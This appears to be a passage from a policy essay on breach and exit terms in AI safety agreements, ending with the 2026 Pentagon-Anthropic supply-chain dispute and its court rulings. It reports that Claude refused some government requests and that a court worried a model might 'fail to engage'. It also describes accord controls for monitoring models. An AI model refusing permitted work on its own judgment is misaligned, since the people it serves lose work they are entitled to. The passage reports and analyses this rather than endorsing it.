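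The first promise can end without a breach by any competitor. If a rumour about a rival's new model convinced Anthropic that it no longer had a lead, it could resume work, and the rival would have no claim even if the rumour was false. Anthropic therefore has more freedom than X would have under a pacing contract with a self-judging clause, because X would still owe Y good faith.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee it. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped a firmer promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Even the earlier promise was revocable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an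 employee who had pushed for the change wrote that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

There is a respectable argument for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises it as a collective-action problem: if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since the admission could have forced a costly pause. The new policy reduces that incentive, but it gives other companies little to rely on when they decide whether to slow down. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

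Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

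This clause is closer to a response to a breach, because it depends on what a rival has done. It also limits how far the response may go, but the least careful developer sets that limit. The other developer has no chance to contest OpenAI's finding.

Such policies have some legal effect. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company is therefore more likely to face penalties for ignoring its published framework than for openly weakening it.

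### Microsoft, OpenAI and the declaration of AGI

An earlier contract between Microsoft and OpenAI let OpenAI change Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if Microsoft disputed the claim. OpenAI's board would make that decision, and the company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, so the declaration could have cut OpenAI's largest investor off from the company's most valuable technology.

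In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. It would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the announcement quoted by Willison, a software developer who has traced the history of the AGI clause.

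They also made the declaration less important. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. OpenAI would therefore gain less by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would lose less if the declaration were wrong.

In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Exclusivity and payments no longer depend on the panel's verdict, but the contract is not public, so it is unclear whether the panel still has any role regarding research methods.

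The panel appears never to have ruled on a declaration, so the contract shows only that two large AI companies were willing to let outsiders decide a question worth billions of dollars to them. An accusation of secret training would be more urgent, so X, Y and Z would need a standing panel like the one described earlier for treaties. The evaluators would give that panel records from inside Y.

A simpler option is to rely on fixed dates, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in the April amendment when they replaced an event they might have argued about. A pacing contract could last six months and lapse unless every party renewed it. X could then leave at the next renewal without accusing Y of anything, and Y would know in advance the earliest day X might resume training.

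## Agreements between a government and a developer

A government that makes an agreement with a developer may also regulate it, buy from it and investigate it. The government can therefore respond to a dispute in ways that no company can, whereas two developers that sign a contract have much the same rights against each other. How far the government can go depends on whether the agreement is a pledge, a contract or a code backed by a statute.

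### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

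1. Internal controls monitor the company's models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

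The quoted passages contain no term on breach, disputes or exit, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm's account of the one-page text, does not mention one either. The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could apply very different standards and both comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

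A signatory can therefore leave by announcing it, or just stop complying. If one company accused another of skipping its audits, nobody would have the job of ruling on it. The accuser could raise the accusation at the regular meetings promised in the accord, publish its evidence or complain to a regulator. The accusation would not justify dropping its own audits, because the text does not make one company's promise depend on another's, but the accuser could leave the pledge without any justification.

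Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company hired auditors by the signatories' end-of-year deadline than whether its controls are "robust". The government appears to have promised nothing in return, so the companies have nothing to enforce against it.

### Whether a broken pledge is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act against a company that broke the accord, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, liability ordinarily requires a representation, omission or promise that is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

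The strength of an FTC case would depend on what the company had said. If it told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when it had hired nobody, that would be a false statement of fact. If it promised to hire an auditor by 31 December and missed the date, the FTC would have to show that the promise had misled customers about something that mattered to them. A company that openly left the accord on 15 December would be harder still to pursue, since customers would know from then on not to rely on its promise.

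Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argue that AI services' express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case. They were writing about a different FTC proposal, and a claim to have hired an auditor would be a better basis for a case because it is much more specific than a claim to be fair.

A successful case could turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The company settled by accepting an order that required independent privacy audits for 20 years, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might likewise be ordered to hire one.

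It is less clear that the present FTC would bring such a case. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order conflicted with the White House's AI policy, according to Mintz (2026). But in 2026 it proposed to treat a company as potentially deceptive if it deliberately designs a system to pursue undisclosed aims that users would not expect, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. State attorneys general can also enforce their own consumer laws, even if the FTC does not act.

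### The EU code of practice

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Unlike the White House Accord, it supports a statute, the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but it does not prohibit models above that threshold.

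A developer can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the AI Act. If it leaves the code, it has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and remained subject to the act. A developer also cannot escape those duties by accusing a competitor of cheating.

The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission both investigates and makes the first decision, but it must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

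### Termination for convenience and for default

A contract gives a developer enforceable rights, but American government contracts usually give the government more ways to end the agreement. The standard terms include two kinds of termination.

Termination for convenience lets an agency end a contract whenever this is in the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agency cancels a $100 million contract after the developer has done $20 million of the work. The agency pays for that work and for reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the developer expected on the rest. A court may intervene if the agency acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

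Termination for default requires a failure by the contractor, such as late delivery. For some failures, the agency must first give the contractor at least ten days to fix the problem. After terminating, the agency can buy the work elsewhere and charge the contractor any extra cost. If a court later finds there was no default, the standard clause treats the termination as one for convenience.

Under that last rule, an agency that wrongly declares a default usually owes only what it would have owed if it had cancelled without accusing anyone. This removes most of the agency's risk in making a false accusation, a risk that a developer still faces when it accuses a competitor. The contractor may also wait a long time to clear its name. The US Navy cancelled the A-12 attack aircraft for default in January 1991, and the dispute with its manufacturers ended with a settlement in 2014.

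The developer normally has no right to terminate the contract for its own convenience. It usually has to keep working while a dispute under the contract is being decided. The agency's contracting officer decides the dispute first, and the developer can appeal that decision to an independent board or a federal court.

| | White House Accord | EU code of practice | Standard US government contract |
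|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer leave? | Yes, at any time | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | Not without the government's consent or a serious breach by it |
| Can the government end it without alleging a breach? | It has no evident obligations to end | Not the developer's duties, which are set by law | Yes, if it pays for work done |
| Who first decides whether the developer complied? | Nobody | The European Commission | The agency's contracting officer |
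| What can a developer lose? | Reputation, and possibly a deception case | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The contract and the cost of replacing it |

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went well beyond these contract remedies in a dispute with Anthropic. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

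In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all such restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the government's terms. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain designation would shut Anthropic out of government work, while the Act would force it to keep working on terms it had rejected.

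Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months.

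The government cited supply-chain risk, not a breach of contract, when it ended the relationship. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could instead have wound down its contracts through ordinary procurement channels.

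Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He objected to Anthropic's terms, its statements to the press and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

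Anthropic would have had few options if it had accused the department of a breach. It could not see the department's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. If officials had used Claude for prohibited surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had found out, it could have gone to court or refused to supply the next model, but the old one would have kept running.

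### Two courts reach different results

Congress has passed two separate laws on supply-chain risk, and the department used both. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March 2026.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | A defence procurement law that refers to sabotage by "an adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to "any person" |
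| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to block the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, it had no chance to respond first | Yes, it received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |

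In California, Judge Rita Lin did not question the department's right to choose another supplier, but she found that it had gone further to make an example of a critic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Lin thought that neither the message nor the discussions were consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

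The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Judge Lin also ruled against several agencies that had dropped Anthropic only because the president told them to.

The majority in Washington focused on what Claude might refuse to do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority also noted that Claude had already refused some government requests.

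The two accounts of the technology are partly compatible. Lin found that Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, but the company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. That is a fair reason for an army to prefer another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat, because the department and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss such refusals.

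The majority avoided that difficulty by reading the 2018 act broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority took "manipulate" to include "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

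If the majority's reading stands, a developer that refuses to change its contract's terms can suffer more than the loss of that contract, even if it has kept every promise. Anthropic's refusal, like Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate the Indus treaty, was not a breach, but the department did not need a breach to act against the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request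 by early December. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### When one party holds every role

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and also set the rule that Anthropic refused to accept. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. The Pentagon then judged that the refusal made Anthropic a risk and imposed the consequences itself.

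The same officials may also shape the government's wider AI policy. Michael and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, are two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring. The FTC could investigate a company for breaking the White House Accord. Before challenging the government over one agreement, a developer would have to consider how officials might treat it under another.

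The best case for such power is that elected governments, not companies, are responsible for national defence. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot wait for a company's permission during an operation. A government may also have to act quickly if it suspects that a developer has secretly broken a safety agreement.

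This is a strong argument for letting a government stop using a product or order a pause in dangerous work. It does not justify letting the government punish a company for its opinions or stop others from trading with it. The government is also not always the more cautious party. In this case, it wanted to remove two limits on the use of AI that the developer wanted to keep.

American courts can protect a company by requiring an agency to act within its statute, explain its decision and give the company notice and a chance to answer, and by forbidding retaliation for speech. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's order, far sooner than any international tribunal described here has settled a dispute over suspending a treaty. But judges often defer to the executive on security. When the appeals court refused to block the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk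 of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict.

A court can also protect a company without keeping its agreement in force. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits, and the department can still give the work to a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses". If the public needs those limits to last, Congress would have to put them in a statute that binds the department whichever company it hires.
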